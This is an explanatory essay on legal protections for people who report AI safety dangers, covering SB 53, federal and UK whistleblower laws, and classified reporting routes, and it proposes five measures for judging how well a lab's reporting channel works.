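In October 2026, OpenAI fired three employees, saying they had broken its rules on sensitive company information. Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, believe OpenAI dismissed them over how they communicated with outside evaluators, according to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). OpenAI disputes this. Outsiders can't tell who is right, but Balesni says former colleagues are now afraid to speak. Even a justified dismissal can make employees afraid to speak if they don't know what they are allowed to share.

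| Law in force | Whom it covers | What they may report | To whom |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Lab employees whose work includes managing the most serious safety risks | A specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or a breach of the Act | State attorney general, federal authorities, certain people inside the lab |
| US laws on federal contractors | Contractors' employees, except on intelligence work | A substantial and specific danger to public health or safety related to the contract | Congress, inspectors general, contract officials |
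| US securities law | Employees who report to the SEC | Misleading investors, and other securities violations | SEC |
| US Defend Trade Secrets Act | Anyone | Trade secrets that help show a suspected violation of law | Government officials or a lawyer, in confidence |
| Britain's Public Interest Disclosure Act | Workers | Crimes, or danger to health or safety | Employers, listed regulators and, in limited cases, others |

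SB 53 also requires the largest labs to provide an anonymous internal route and to update the sender every month. But it doesn't protect an employee who tells METR about a danger, because private evaluators aren't on its list of recipients. It doesn't cover the substation tester at all, because she works for a software supplier. It also may not cover reports of a reliability problem that wastes money or gives some patients bad advice, since that can fall well below the level of a catastrophe.

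Many worrying things a lab might do are legal. CSET quotes an open letter by current and former lab employees, who complained that ordinary whistleblower protections focus on illegal activity. CSET's proposed secure line would therefore also take reports that a lab has broken its own commitments or threatened national security. CSET also suggests paying whistleblowers to offset the damage to their careers, as the SEC already does in successful cases with large penalties.

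The AI Whistleblower Protection Act, a federal bill that Senator Chuck Grassley introduced in May 2025, would fill part of the gap. It would protect employees and contractors who report a failure to deal with a substantial danger from AI, even if nobody has broken a law. Neither chamber had passed it by the end of 2025, so anyone relying on it would need to check whether Congress has acted since.

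Classified information narrows the choice further, because none of these laws lets a person give it to a journalist or an uncleared engineer. Suppose the NSA analyst believes his superiors are suppressing the warning about the substation controller. He can go to the NSA's inspector general, who has 14 days to decide whether the complaint is credible. The agency's director then has 7 days to send it to Congress's intelligence committees. Twenty-one days is far too long when an attack is under way. The procedure also covers serious abuses and violations of law, not differences of opinion about policy, so a dispute over whether to write a tear line might not qualify. The analyst would do better to ask for a review within the agency first, and keep a record of who refused and why.

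### Five measures for any channel

| Measure | How to count it | What to watch for |
|---|---|---|
| Time to the first qualified reader | From sending to the first reading by someone who can judge the concern | An automatic receipt isn't a reader |
| Share of reports answered | Reports that get a decision, divided by all reports | "Thank you" isn't a decision |
| Share of findings the lab may read | Findings its engineers receive in usable form, divided by all findings | A bare score leaves them guessing |
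| Time to repair | From the report to a successful retest | Cases still open must stay in the figure |
| Outside check | Whether someone independent can test the other four | An auditor whom the channel can dismiss isn't independent |

The Medicare case shows why the first measure needs the word "qualified". Someone noticed OpenAI's email after almost 36 hours, which was slow. Australia's AI Safety Institute heard of the email only after nine days, so the channel hardly worked for the question of whether the agent could be trusted.

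Time to repair is easy to distort by leaving out flaws that haven't been repaired. If a lab repairs four of nine reported flaws in 2, 4, 6 and 8 days, and the other five are still open after 60 days, the average for the repaired flaws is 5 days, but the median for all nine is more than 60. A channel should also publish its figures by severity, because otherwise staff can improve them by clearing the easy cases first.

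An auditor can check the first two measures by sending realistic test reports without warning the staff who handle them. If 18 of 20 get a proper answer, the rate is 90%, with a 95% interval of about 70% to 97% by the Wilson formula. That result would cast doubt on a channel's claim to answer 99% of its reports. Tests should be few because they take up engineers' time, and the auditor must be ready to cancel a test before anybody restricts a model because of it.

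Even a classified centre could publish most of these figures once a year, since a median time doesn't reveal anything about a source. If it received only a few reports, the figures might reveal more, and it could publish ranges instead. The share of findings that labs may read is especially important for a classified centre, because it could collect hundreds of reports from labs and release almost nothing to their engineers.
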